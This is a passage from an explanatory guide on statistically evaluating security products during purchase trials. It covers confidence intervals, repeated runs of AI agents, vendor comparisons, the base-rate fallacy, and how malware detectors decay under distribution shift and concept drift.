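(x + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± (z√n/(n + z²)) × √(p(1 − p) + z²/(4n)).

The first part amounts to adding about two caught and two missed attacks to the score, which pulls an extreme result towards 50%. The interval runs from 70% to 97% for 18 caught out of 20, from 83% to 94% for 90 out of 100, and from 88% to 92% for 900 out of 1,000. Halving the width takes about four times as many attacks.

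The Wilson interval can be unreliable when the true rate is extremely close to 0 or 1, which matters in security. It can then contain the true rate as little as 84% of the time. An exact interval, which extends the reasoning behind r²⁰ to any score, always contains the true rate at least 95% of the time. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" because it is usually wider than it needs to be. A buyer who mainly wants to avoid overstating a product's recall may accept the extra width.

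### What repeated runs measure

Each attack counts once in both kinds of interval. An agent may catch an attack in one run and miss it in the next, so the evaluator has to decide what counts as a catch.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) distinguish two measures in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents. The older one, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. It suits programming, where a developer can try several generated programs and keep the one that works. Customers usually get a single attempt, so Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed. Both measures are averages over the cases.

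The two detectors described earlier both have an average recall of 90%. The inconsistent one has a one-in-ten chance of missing any given attack, while the consistent one always misses the same tenth of attacks.

| Runs per attack | Inconsistent: at least one catch | Inconsistent: all catches | Consistent: both measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 73% | 90% |
| 8 | almost 100% | 43% | 90% |

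A single run over 100 attacks will probably not distinguish the consistent product from the inconsistent one, because both will score about 90. A second run over the same attacks will, because the inconsistent product has a 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% chance of changing its verdict on each attack. About 18 of its 100 verdicts will therefore differ between runs, while the consistent product's verdicts will all stay the same.

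Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k for a case by dividing the number of ways to pick k of its successful runs by the number of ways to pick k of all its runs. An attack caught in seven of eight runs has 21 pairs of successful runs out of 28 pairs, so its estimated pass^2 is 75%. Squaring 7/8 gives 77%, and this method slightly overestimates pass^2 on average. The evaluator needs at least k runs of each case, so measuring pass^8 on 100 attacks takes at least 800 runs.

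The best agent that Yao and colleagues tested on τ-bench's retail tasks, built on the now long-outdated GPT-4o, succeeded about 61% of the time on average but succeeded in all eight runs on fewer than 25% of the tasks. If it had had a 61% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded in all eight runs on only about 2% of them. If it had always solved some tasks and never solved the others, it would have done so on 61%. The actual result falls between these two, which suggests that the agent was reliable on some tasks and erratic on others.

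*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the test to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^k by average success to measure consistency. With three runs, the inconsistent security product would score 0.81 and the consistent one 1. But the higher score doesn't necessarily make the consistent product the better choice, because an attacker who finds one of its blind spots can use it against every customer until the vendor fixes it.

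The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If a scanner has a 1% chance of flagging a given harmless file each night, independently of other nights, it has a 26% chance of flagging that file at least once in 30 nights. A scanner that flags the same 1% of files every night is less of a nuisance, since the analyst can add those files to a list of exceptions.

### More runs or more attacks

Staging a new attack can take an expert hours, but rerunning an old one takes only computing time. A buyer might therefore run each of 20 attacks ten times, hoping to get a precise result.

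Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows why this only works up to a point. Let V be the variance between cases, meaning how much the chance of a catch differs from one attack to another. Let W be the average variance between runs of the same attack. With n attacks and K runs of each, the variance of the measured recall is

(V + W/K)/n.

Running each attack more times reduces only the error from W, the variance between runs of the same attack, while adding attacks also reduces the error from V, the variance between attacks. For the inconsistent product, V is zero and W is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. For the consistent product, V is 0.09 and W is zero. With 100 attacks run once each, both products have a standard error (the typical distance of a measured average from the true one) of 3 percentage points. Running each attack ten times reduces this to about 1 point for the inconsistent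 product but leaves it at 3 for the consistent one. Running 1,000 different attacks once each reduces it to about 1 point for both.

Real products lie in between. Miller gives an example in which the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the cases. Running each case twice instead of once reduces the variance by a third, four times by half, and six times by five ninths. More runs can never reduce it by more than two thirds. In that example, 100 attacks run four times each give the same precision as 200 attacks run once.

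Miller also warns against lowering the temperature to remove variation between runs. At temperature zero, an agent might always escalate an attack that it escalates 60% of the time at its normal setting, and never escalate one that it normally escalates 40% of the time. This moves the variation from W, which reruns can average out, to V, which they can't. In one of his examples, with true-or-false questions, this triples the smallest variance an evaluator could reach.

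The worst mistake is to count repeated runs of the same attack as independent samples. An evaluator who runs 20 attacks ten times each, and sees the product catch all 200, might put n = 200 into the formula and report a lower limit of 98.5% on recall. If the product gives the same result every time, ten runs of an attack provide no more information than one, so the correct lower limit is still 86%, the figure for n = 20.

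### Variants of one attack

Evaluators often add cases to a trial by making variants of an attack, such as the same malicious program with a different file name or the same fraudulent email in ten wordings. Products tend to catch all the variants of an attack or none of them, so the variants are not independent cases.

Miller measured the effect of grouped questions on public tests of language models. One reading test has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and misinterpreting one passage is likely to produce several wrong answers. The usual formula gave a standard error of 0.44 points. Allowing for the grouping roughly tripled it, to 1.34. On another reading test the correction was only 10%, so an evaluator can't guess its size beforehand.

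Testing variants in equal-sized groups multiplies the variance of measured recall by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants in a group and ρ is the correlation between their results. Suppose a trial has 100 attacks, with ten variants of each of ten techniques. With a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 5.5 times as large, and the trial gives about as much information as 18 independent attacks. If the product catches all 100, treating them as independent gives a lower limit of 97% on recall. If the variants of a technique always succeed or fail together, the trial has only ten independent cases, and the limit is 74%.

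*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study in which models answer the same question in several wordings, handles the problem by resampling whole questions. In a security trial, the evaluator would draw ten techniques at random from the ten, allowing repeats, keep all the variants of each one drawn, and recalculate the recall. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval, though a rough one with only ten techniques. The study also cites Messing's 2026 finding that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small. A correct interval would then be 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide as the reported one.

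Variants are still useful when a company is worried about one technique, such as fraudulent invoices. A hundred differently worded fake invoices are a reasonable sample of the cases it cares about, but they can't support a claim about attacks in general.

### Comparing two vendors

Trials usually end in a comparison of vendors. If vendors A and B face the same 100 attacks, neither gets an easier set, and the evaluator can compare their results attack by attack.

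| | B catches | B misses |
|---|---|---|
| A catches | 82 | 9 |
| A misses | 3 | 6 |

A has caught 91 attacks and B has caught 85. They agree on 88 attacks, so the comparison depends on the other 12, of which A caught nine and B caught three. If the products were equally good, each of these 12 would be like a coin toss, and the chance of nine or more heads in 12 tosses is 299/4,096, or 7.3%. A nine-to-three split in B's favour would have been equally striking, so the chance of a split at least this uneven in either direction is 14.6%. This p-value of about 0.15 comes from the exact form of McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947.

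A's lead is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A split of ten to two would have been, with a p-value of 0.04, so a single attack can decide whether a result is significant. If two products disagree on five attacks or fewer, no split can be significant, since even five to nil has a p-value of 0.06.

A p-value of 0.15 doesn't show that the products are equal either. The 95% interval for A's lead runs from about −1 to +13 points, so A could be much better. If the evaluator treated the two scores as separate samples instead of pairing them, the interval would be wider, from −3 to +15. Miller recommends pairing for this reason, and notes that it helps most when the same cases are difficult for both products. If the same proportions held over 200 attacks, the split would be 18 to six and the p-value would be 0.02.

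For language-model agents, some of the 12 disagreements may be due to chance. Two runs of the inconsistent product would disagree on about 18 attacks out of 100. Random disagreements favour neither vendor, but they can hide a real difference. Running each product several times and comparing their average results on each attack removes much of this noise.

A buyer could enter one product in the trial twice under different names to see how big a gap appears when the true difference is zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes this kind of check, comparing two samples from the same model. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, reports that the same model can differ from itself by more than the published gap between two models, and that a two-point gap on a few thousand cases is often noise.

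Each extra vendor in a trial makes a fluke result more likely. Five vendors make ten pairs, and if all five were equally good and the ten comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one pair would pass the 5% test is about 40%. A simple correction is to divide the threshold by the number of pairs, which here means requiring a p-value below 0.005. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, tested six language models on 1,497 shared questions in 14 subjects. Claims that one model ranked above another held up only when the analysis included both pairing and a correction for multiple comparisons. Extra vendors also make it more likely that one gets a perfect score by luck. If five vendors each have a true recall of 90% and their misses are independent, the chance that at least one catches 20 attacks out of 20 is 48%.

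Even a statistically solid ranking may change under a different test, because confidence intervals don't account for differences in study design. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (Le, 2026) describes three comparisons of intrusion-detection algorithms. One puts random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, at 99.9% accuracy, ahead of two kinds of neural network at 98%. Another ranks deep feed-forward networks first, and the third ranks recurrent networks first. Le argues that differences in study design best explain the contradiction, because they can shift scores by more than the gaps between the algorithms.

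### Why precision collapses in real use

Recall is calculated only from attacks and the false-positive rate only from harmless activity, so neither depends on how common attacks are. Precision does, and attacks nearly always make up a far larger share of a trial than of an ordinary day.

A hypothetical product has a recall of 99% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Its trial has 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless events. The company's network produces a million events a day, of which 20 are malicious.

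| | Trial | One day in use |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious events | 1,000 | 20 |
| Harmless events | 1,000 | 999,980 |
| Real alarms | 990 | about 20 |
| False alarms | 1 | about 1,000 |
| Precision | 99.9% | 2% |

The general formula takes one step. With A malicious and H harmless events, recall R and false-positive rate F, the product raises A × R real alarms and H × F false ones. The odds that an alarm is real are therefore

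(A/H) × (R/F).

The second factor is a property of the product and is 990 in both columns. The first is 1 in the trial and about 1/50,000 in use, so in use the product raises roughly one real alarm for every 50 false ones. Perfect recall would hardly help, because the product would still raise about 1,000 false alarms a day. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.002%, or 20 false alarms a day.

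Axelsson (2000) made this argument with nearly the same figures in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The base-rate fallacy is ignoring how rare something is when judging a sign of it. Axelsson imagined a site with a few dozen computers, a million log records a day and two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. He grouped the records in tens, which made 100,000 events a day, two of them malicious. With 100 false alarms a day, at most 2% of alarms would be real. Even a detector with perfect recall would need a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Cutting its recall to 70% would only lower that share to 58%, so he concluded that false alarms were the limiting factor.

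Axelsson assumed the number of intrusions, as he admitted, and also how many false alarms the person reading them would tolerate. He found no experiments on security staff, but studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most people would stop trusting a device long before half its alarms were false. The single security officer at his site could easily have checked two or three alarms a day, but Axelsson thought the officer would learn to ignore them all if only a small share were real.

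Researchers still commit the base-rate fallacy. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) list it among ten common pitfalls in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, and found it fully present in 10% of 30 papers from leading security conferences. A related fault, the use of unsuitable performance measures, was at least partly present in more than half of the papers. In one of their examples, a detector catches 99% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 1%. Its receiver operating characteristic curve looks excellent, but with 100 harmless cases for every attack, it raises 100 false alarms for every 99 attacks it catches. They recommend reporting precision and recall, but warn that precision also misleads if the test contains too many attacks.

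The buyer can correct for that by putting the expected number of attacks into the formula, but the result depends on a tiny false-positive rate, which a small trial can't measure. One false alarm in 1,000 harmless events is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.56% on the Wilson interval, or 5,600 false alarms a day. By the rule of three, supporting a rate of 0.002% or lower would take about 150,000 harmless events without a false alarm. The company's own traffic would supply that many in a few hours, but events from one network on one afternoon resemble each other, so they count as far fewer independent cases. Somebody also has to check whether each alarm was false.

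### Filtering and grouping the alarms

A vendor could fairly object that analysts no longer read raw alarms, because other software filters and groups them first. Arithmetic shows how much this can help.

Suppose a triage agent reads all 1,020 alarms, escalates 95% of the real ones and dismisses 98% of the false ones. The analyst then receives about 19 real alarms and 20 false ones, so precision rises from 2% to 48%. Recall falls from 99% to 94% (0.99 × 0.95) because the agent misses some of the real alarms.

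The agent can do this only if it has evidence that the detector lacked, such as the account's login history. If both judge the same few measurements, the agent may well repeat the detector's mistakes. Its two rates must also come from alarms that the detector raised, because the harmless events that set off a detector are the ones that look most like attacks. A triage agent that easily dismisses ordinary events may do much worse on these. Erbacher and colleagues (2022) argue in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that researchers should analyse false positives as closely as true ones. For a buyer, that means asking what caused the false alarms as well as how many there were.

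Axelsson's grouping of records in tens left the base rate unchanged because it reduced malicious and harmless cases by the same factor. Merging alarms by cause works better when the false alarms have few causes. If 1,000 false alarms come from 40 causes, such as a nightly backup that sets off the same alarm on 25 machines, and 20 real alarms come from two intrusions, the analyst opens 42 groups instead of 1,020 alarms. Two of the groups are real, so precision rises to about 5%.

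Another method is to raise an alarm only if several related events look malicious. Suppose the product requires three suspicious events in a group of ten. If false alarms occurred at random, with a probability of 0.1% per event, a harmless group would contain three about once in 8 million groups. At 100,000 groups a day, that is one false alarm in almost three months, and the product would still catch practically every intrusion that left ten traces.

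But false alarms seldom occur at random. The backup looks suspicious in many of its events for the same reason. If all ten events in a harmless group always set off the detector together, the rule would produce 100 false groups a day against two real ones, and precision would be back at 2%. A rule that counts suspicious events filters out scattered false alarms but not bunched ones, and only bunched ones are easy to merge. A vendor that promises both filtering and merging should be able to show the raw alarms from a customer's network next to the grouped ones.

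Grouping alarms also changes what counts as a miss. Axelsson noted that a detector needs a certain amount of data before anyone can say it has missed an intrusion, and he thought the amount should vary with the type of intrusion. An analyst who dismisses a group of 25 backup alarms in one click also dismisses any real alarm that the software wrongly put in the group. A buyer can test for this by staging some of the attacks on machines that are already producing false alarms.

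## Why does a good result fail to carry over to another network or a later month?

The margins of error in a trial apply only if later cases come from the same source as the tested ones. Suppose a product that watches logins learns from an office where everyone goes home at six. A login at three in the morning there usually means a stolen password, so the product does well by flagging it. Then a hospital installs the same product. A hundred nurses and doctors log in every night, and the product raises 700 false alarms a week because the link it learned between late logins and stolen passwords doesn't hold at the hospital.

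Distribution shift is a difference between the data a product was built or tested on and the data it processes in use. It can come from a change of place, as at the hospital, or from changes over time, such as the office opening a branch in another time zone a year later. Shift that builds up over time is called concept drift. Attackers may also cause shift by noticing what a product catches and changing what they do.

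A larger trial doesn't solve these problems. Staging 1,000 attacks at the office instead of 100 would give a more precise estimate of the detection rate there, but the hospital needs to know the rate on its own network.

### From the sandbox to real computers

Researchers have carefully measured how a change of environment affects malware detection. A behavioural detector classifies a program by what it does when it runs, such as which files it creates and which other programs it starts. Researchers usually train these detectors on recordings from a sandbox, an isolated machine where analysts can run suspicious programs safely. Customers, however, use them on endpoints, the laptops and servers where people work.

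Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, tested three published detector designs on both sandbox and endpoint data. The endpoint data came from an antivirus vendor's customers in more than 100 countries, who ran the programs during their ordinary work between January and July 2018. It held about a million recordings of 26,000 programs, of which about 900 were malicious. The sandbox data covered about 150,000 programs from two commercial sandboxes. The researchers trained the detectors on programs first seen before April 2018, tested them on later ones, and compared recall with each detector set to flag 1% of harmless programs.

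| Training recordings | Test recordings | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Sandbox | about 95% |
| Sandbox | Endpoints | about 17% |
| Endpoints | Endpoints | about 49% |

A detector that seemed nearly perfect in the laboratory missed five out of six malicious programs on real computers. Training it on endpoint recordings helped a lot, but it still missed about half.

These figures are for the behavioural detector alone, not the whole antivirus product. Vendors run a chain of checks, starting with lists of known malicious files, and the behavioural detector runs only on programs that the earlier checks could not classify. If the earlier checks catch 95% of malware and the behavioural detector catches 49% of the rest, the whole product catches about 97%. For the same reason, a buyer who compares vendors on a standard collection of known malware is mostly comparing their earlier checks.

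Much of the gap comes from the detector's place in the chain. When Kaya and colleagues gave the sandbox test the same mix of malware families as the endpoint data, one design's recall fell from 93% to 63%, even though every recording still came from the same sandbox. Malware from no known family made up 24% of the endpoint malware but only 5% of the sandbox malware, and it was much harder to catch. The harmless programs on endpoints were also harder to classify. Many were updates to Microsoft's antivirus program, which make the same kind of sensitive changes to a computer as malware.

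Programs also behave differently on different computers. The launcher for the online game Roblox either downloads a long list of files or starts the game, depending on what the user clicks. In one sandbox it only downloaded files, and in the other it wrote a log and stopped, so a detector trained on those recordings has no examples of someone playing the game.

### Doubtful labels

The Roblox programs caused a second problem. The researchers labelled programs using VirusTotal, which scans a file with dozens of antivirus engines, and counted a program as malicious if more than five engines flagged it. Under this rule, six of the 19 Roblox programs in the endpoint training data were malicious, but none of the 29 in the test data were. The detector learned to associate Roblox with malware, and gave Roblox programs well over twice the average score for harmless programs.

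Many studies avoid this problem by leaving out files on which the engines disagree. When Kaya and colleagues dropped every program that between one and 19 engines had flagged, the endpoint-trained detector's recall rose from 49% to 67%, although the detector itself had not changed. A buyer who agrees to exclude disputed cases from a trial inflates the vendor's results in the same way.

Antivirus engines can also agree and be wrong. *AndroTruth* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected 8,172 malicious Android apps whose family names came from published expert analyses. Two automatic tools that derive names from antivirus results agreed with each other but contradicted the experts on a quarter of the apps both had named. Classifiers trained on the experts' names were more than 96% accurate, compared with about 60% for those trained on antivirus-derived names. Naming a family is a finer distinction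 than telling malicious from harmless, so these figures overstate the problem for an ordinary trial. But some apps from one family, Gigabud, had no antivirus detections, and a common rule would have listed them as harmless.

Kaya and colleagues note that VirusTotal's results for a new file take about a year to settle. A buyer who wants to include this week's attacks in the trial must either accept less certain labels or pay an analyst to examine the files.

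### How far the endpoint result reaches

Kaya and colleagues tried several remedies. They softened the labels of doubtful files, matched the training malware to the malware found on endpoints, and trained the detector to give the same output for different recordings of one program. Recall on endpoints rose from 17% to 22% for sandbox-trained detectors and from 49% to 52% for endpoint-trained ones.

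The data comes from 2018 and from one vendor's customers, and the detectors were research designs rather than commercial products. A vendor also has far more endpoint recordings to learn from. Recall rose from 35% with a quarter of the researchers' endpoint data to 41% with half and 46% with all of it, so more data would probably help, though the researchers doubt that it would close the gap.

Sandbox tests remain common. *What Malware Actually Does* (2026) trains and tests its classifier on programs run in a sandbox. In *Trident* (2026), the language model Gemini-3 used sandbox reports to catch about 96% of the malware, while flagging about 9% of the harmless programs. That result can't be used to predict how well the model would do on recordings from real computers.

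### Learning the laboratory instead of the attack

A learned detector uses whatever separates the malicious examples from the harmless ones, including spurious correlations created by the lab setup. In one of Kaya and colleagues' sandboxes, a file name connected with Spotify appeared in the recordings of 3% of programs, all of them malware. On real computers it appeared for 0.2% of programs, none of them malware. The researchers found more than 100 such artifacts and attributed them to the software that happened to be installed on each sandbox.

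The detector also learned to treat short recordings as a sign of malware, because some malware does little or nothing in a sandbox and so leaves a short recording. This raised its score in the sandbox but lowered it on endpoints, where short recordings are no more likely than long ones to come from malware.

Testing in a second laboratory exposes some of these shortcuts. One detector caught 95% of malware in the sandbox it was trained on and 61% in a second sandbox. It caught only 11% on endpoints, so passing in two laboratories is still weak evidence that a detector will work there.

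Arp and colleagues showed that when harmless and malicious samples come from different sources, a detector can learn to tell the sources apart. They mixed 10,000 harmless apps from Google's app store with 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese stores, and a well-known detector called Drebin caught 96% of the malware. When the malicious apps also came from Google's store, it caught 85%. The address play.google.com was among the five strongest signs of a harmless app, so Drebin had partly learned which store an app came from. Its accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, so a buyer who looked at accuracy alone would have missed the problem.

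"Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security" describes another case, a widely used recording of network traffic in which malicious software spreads through a small network of household devices. All normal activity seems to stop when the attack begins. Kitsune, a detector made of many neural networks, caught 88% of the attack traffic at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A method that only counted packets in ten-second windows caught 99.6%. The attack was so conspicuous that the recording can't be used to tell whether the neural networks added anything.

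Staged attacks in a trial leave similar marks. They often come from one or two machines that the evaluator set up last week, during the evaluator's working hours, against victim computers that nobody uses. A product that learns on site could learn to recognize any of these marks. A triage agent could also rely on them, for example if the logs show that the alert came from a computer called "attack-test-1". The evaluator can check by running harmless jobs from the attacking machines. If the product raises alarms on those too, it may have learned to recognize the machines instead of the attacks. Running a crude rule alongside the product, as Arp and colleagues did with their packet counter, shows whether the staged attacks were too easy to detect.

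### Three rules for a test across time

Researchers often test a detector by cross-validation. They shuffle a collection of files, split it into ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, and repeat this until each part has served as the test. Shuffling mixes files from different years, and malware comes in families of similar programs, so the training set contains a relative of almost every program in the test. When a new family appears, a customer's product has not been trained on any of its members.

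Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, proposed three rules for a realistic test:

1. Every training example must be older than every test example.
2. In each test period, the malicious and the harmless examples must come from the same months.
3. The test must contain a realistic share of malware, which they put at about 10% for Android apps.

The second rule prevents the detector from using an app's age to identify malware. If the malware in a test is three years older than the harmless apps, the detector can separate them by whether they use functions added to the operating system during those three years. The third rule guards against the base-rate problem.

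Drebin, an Android malware detector, had an F1 of 0.91 under cross-validation on about 130,000 apps from 2014 to 2016. When it was trained on the 2014 apps and tested on the later ones, its F1 fell to 0.58. The same change lowered the F1 of MaMaDroid, another published detector, from 0.83 to 0.32.

Breaking only the third rule could hide the decay completely. With the same split between 2014 and later years, but with malware making up 90% of the apps in both training and testing, Drebin's F1 was 0.94, slightly below the 0.95 that a product would score by flagging every app.

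### Area under time

A single F1 for two years doesn't show when the product got worse. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore compute the score separately for each period and summarise the series as the area under time, or AUT. With N periods and a score f for each, it is

AUT = (1/(N − 1)) × the sum, for k from 1 to N − 1, of (f(k) + f(k + 1))/2.

AUT averages the scores from each pair of neighbouring periods, then averages the results. A product with a perfect score in every period has an AUT of 1. Here are two invented products over four quarters, with F1 as the score.

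| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | AUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Product B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

Product A's pairs average 0.85, 0.70 and 0.50, with an overall mean of 0.68. A would win a first-quarter trial by a wide margin, but B is better over the year.

The ranking of real detectors also changed over time. In Pendlebury and colleagues' test, Drebin led in the first months, but a neural network had the higher AUT over the full 24 months, 0.64 against 0.58. MaMaDroid, which had the best published scores, had an AUT of 0.32.

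The neural network's lead did not last either. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended the study in *TESSERACT*, using 259,230 apps and testing on four later years instead of two. Drebin's F1 was 0.47 and the neural network's was 0.36. The ranking of two detectors can therefore depend on how long a period the test covers, so a buyer who signs a three-year contract needs a ranking from a longer test than one who can leave after six months.

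AUT also doesn't show whether performance is rising or falling. A product whose score falls steadily from 0.90 to 0.50 over a year has the same AUT as one that stays at 0.70, but most buyers would rather have the second at the end of that year. Buyers should ask for the score in each test period as well as the AUT.

In both versions of the study, the researchers left out apps that only one to three antivirus engines had flagged, which made the test somewhat too easy. The same kind of exclusion raised the result for Kaya and colleagues' detector from 49% to 67%.

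### How fast detectors decay

More recently, Zeng, Xian and colleagues (2026), in *Moirae*, trained several detectors on Android apps from 2011 to 2016 and tested them on apps from each of the next five years. The accuracy of one detector, CL-Malware, fell from 92.46% on apps from 2017 to 61.50% on apps from 2021. Because about half the apps in the collection were malicious, guessing would have scored about 50%. The F1 score of another detector, DroidEvolver, fell from 0.92 to 0.60.

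Detectors also decay outside Android. *DRIFT* (2026) examines detectors of the domain names that some malicious software generates by formula to contact its operators. Detectors trained on names from 2017 missed a substantial share of the kinds that appeared later. Those trained on data from 2023 began with low error rates but got worse quickly within one or two years.

A detector can fail in a later month because it relies on file properties that no longer indicate what they did in the training data. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) records whether each property points towards malware or harmless software in the training data, then checks whether it still points the same way in the next month or quarter. *McNdroid* (2026), a test collection that covers 12 years of Android malware, reports that long-term drift changed detectors' explanations as well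 as their scores.

Some fields drift less than others. Kan and colleagues found milder drift in malicious Windows programs and PDF files than in Android apps. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (Kalný, Jureček and Stamp, 2026) mentions a 2012 study that found no significant drift within malware families, although it examined few families and only features readable without running the program. A buyer therefore can't use a figure for Android apps to predict how fast an email filter will lose accuracy.

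A stronger objection from vendors is that customers don't use a frozen detector. Commercial products receive updates, sometimes daily, so the fall from 92% to 62% is closer to what would happen if the updates stopped. Research supports retraining as a remedy. Kalný and colleagues describe an experiment in which one detector was retrained on a fixed schedule and another only when its input data seemed to have changed. The second was retrained about 40% less often, and its accuracy stayed within 0.5% of the first's.

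A vendor can retrain only on cases whose true labels it knows, and those labels often arrive late. Kalný and colleagues point out that the most common way to notice drift, watching a detector's error rate, requires the labels immediately. When a triage agent wrongly dismisses an attack, it produces no error message, and the security team may not learn of the mistake for months, if at all.

One partial way around this needs no labels. Kalný and colleagues train a second classifier to tell one period's files from the next period's. If it does no better than chance, the two periods look alike, and if it separates them easily, something has shifted. A buyer with some technical help could use the same method to compare the trial's cases with files from the company's own computers. The method can raise a false alarm because the second classifier will also respond to differences unrelated to attacks.

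A buyer can also measure decay directly if the vendor keeps old versions. Running January's version, without updates, on files first seen from February to May gives four monthly scores and an AUT. Running the updated product on the same files as they appear shows how much of the decay the vendor's updates repair. The updated product's scores matter more to the buyer, but the old version's scores show how much the buyer depends on updates.

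### Do language models resist drift?

Zeng and colleagues built Moirae to avoid losing accuracy over time. It runs an app for two minutes on an emulated phone, and several language-model agents then examine the screenshots, the changes from screen to screen, and the system functions the app calls. Another agent weighs their findings and gives a verdict. The researchers did not train the models on any malware collection. Moirae's accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% on apps from each of the five years. On the 2021 apps, it was about 91%, compared with 62% for CL-Malware.

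Researchers have plausibly suggested that the code of malicious apps changes quickly, while the aims behind it, such as extortion or sending paid text messages, change slowly. A model that recognises these aims should therefore stay accurate for longer than one that recognises only particular code.

The test can't confirm this, because it breaks the first of Pendlebury and colleagues' rules. CL-Malware's training data included nothing later than 2016. Moirae's language models came out years after the newest app in the test, and their training text probably included news stories, security reports and technical analyses about the malware of 2017 to 2021. Because Moirae analyses behaviour, the models may well not recognise individual apps, but general knowledge of the period's scams would help them just as much. To separate understanding from hindsight, the researchers would have to test the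 models on apps that first appeared after the models' training ended.

A second weakness of the comparison is that Moirae and CL-Malware were probably tested on different sets of apps. Over the whole five years, Moirae had an accuracy of 89% and an F1 of 0.80, while CL-Malware had an accuracy of 85% and an F1 of 0.85. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that malware made up about a quarter of the apps in Moirae's test and about half in CL-Malware's. A product that never raised an alarm would therefore have been about 75% accurate on Moirae's test. Moirae had the higher F1 on two other collections, where the shares of malware were similar, but those collections are also older than its language models.

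Moirae was also somewhat affected by drift. Its recall fell to about 77% on apps from 2021, which Zeng and colleagues attribute mainly to malicious behaviour that did not appear during the two minutes on the emulated phone. That problem comes from where the apps were run, much like the one with the sandboxes.

The same caution applies to Gemini-3's result in *Trident*. The researchers trained their other detectors on programs from September 2019 and tested them on programs from later months, but Gemini-3 is much newer, so its training data may cover the test programs. A model that already knows old attacks is useful to a buyer because many of them are still in circulation, but a high score on them is weak evidence that it will detect next year's. When a vendor offers a benchmark result for a product built on a language model, the buyer should ask when the model's training data ends and when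 the test cases first appeared.

### When attackers react

A test ordered by date reflects some adaptation by attackers, because the people who wrote malware in 2021 had already encountered the security products of 2020. But it doesn't show how attackers would react to the product being tested. The evaluator chooses the staged attacks in advance and replays them, so they stay the same even when the product catches them, whereas real attackers may try something else. The product's recall may therefore be lower in use than in the test.

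It is hard to say how much lower a product's results will be on another network or in a later month, and the drop will differ from one product to another. Attackers have more reason to study a product that protects thousands of companies than one that protects ten, so a product can become less effective as more companies adopt it. Buyers have to choose a product before they can see whether this happens.

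Kaya and colleagues left deliberate attacks on the detector out of their study, but their detectors still lost most of their recall because of ordinary differences between computers. A product that fails under those conditions is unlikely to do better against someone trying to defeat it, but a product that copes with them may still fail against a determined attacker. A replay can therefore rule out a bad product but can't establish that a product is good. Arp and colleagues recommend that researchers assume an adversary who knows the system and looks for its weaknesses, and they call this part of an evaluation mandatory.

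### Ten common pitfalls

Besides the base-rate fallacy, Arp and colleagues looked for nine other faults in the 30 papers they reviewed. Two reviewers read each paper, a third settled disputes, and the papers' authors got the benefit of the doubt. The table gives the share of papers in which each fault was at least partly present. For some faults, the study's text supports only a minimum share.

| Pitfall | Papers affected | The same fault in a trial |
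|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias: the data doesn't represent the real problem | 90% | The evaluator stages whatever attacks the tools make easy |
| Label inaccuracy: the ground truth contains errors | at least 17% | An attack that failed to run counts as a miss |
| Data snooping: the system learns from data it wouldn't have in use | 73% | The vendor has already trained on the test files |
| Spurious correlations: the system learns an irrelevant mark | at least 20% | Every attack comes from the same machine |
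| Biased parameter selection: the test data decides the settings | at least 17% | The vendor picks the alarm threshold after seeing the score |
| Inappropriate baseline: no fair comparison | at least 17% | Nobody runs the old product or a simple rule on the same cases |
| Inappropriate performance measures | over 50% | The buyer ranks vendors by accuracy |
| Base-rate fallacy | at least 17% | The buyer expects the trial's precision in daily use |
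| Laboratory-only evaluation | over 50% | The product never sees the company's live traffic |
| Inappropriate threat model: attackers don't target the system | over 50% | Staged attackers never react |

Every paper had at least three of the ten faults. Arp and colleagues wrote to the papers' authors, and all 49 who replied agreed that their own paper might have at least one. The count covers academic research, so it doesn't measure how common the faults are in buyers' trials. Still, these papers had passed review by specialists at the best conferences, and a purchasing team with three weeks and a few dozen attacks has less protection against the same mistakes.

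Representative data may be impossible to get, and Arp and colleagues concede that researchers can often only reduce sampling bias. They suggest testing on several different estimates of the real mix of cases and reporting each result separately. A trial could report one score on the company's own past incidents, one on recent public malware and one on staged attacks. If the three scores differ widely, their average is not much use.

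### Tuning on the test cases

Other faults take only discipline to avoid. The most tempting one in a trial is tuning the product on the cases that will decide its score, often with good intentions. For example, the product misses six of 20 attacks, the vendor's engineer spends an afternoon adjusting it, and the next day it misses one of the same 20.

Tuning is legitimate, since a product should fit the network it protects. But the second score comes from a rerun of the same 20 attacks, so it can't show the buyer whether the engineer taught the product to recognise a whole kind of attack or only those five examples.

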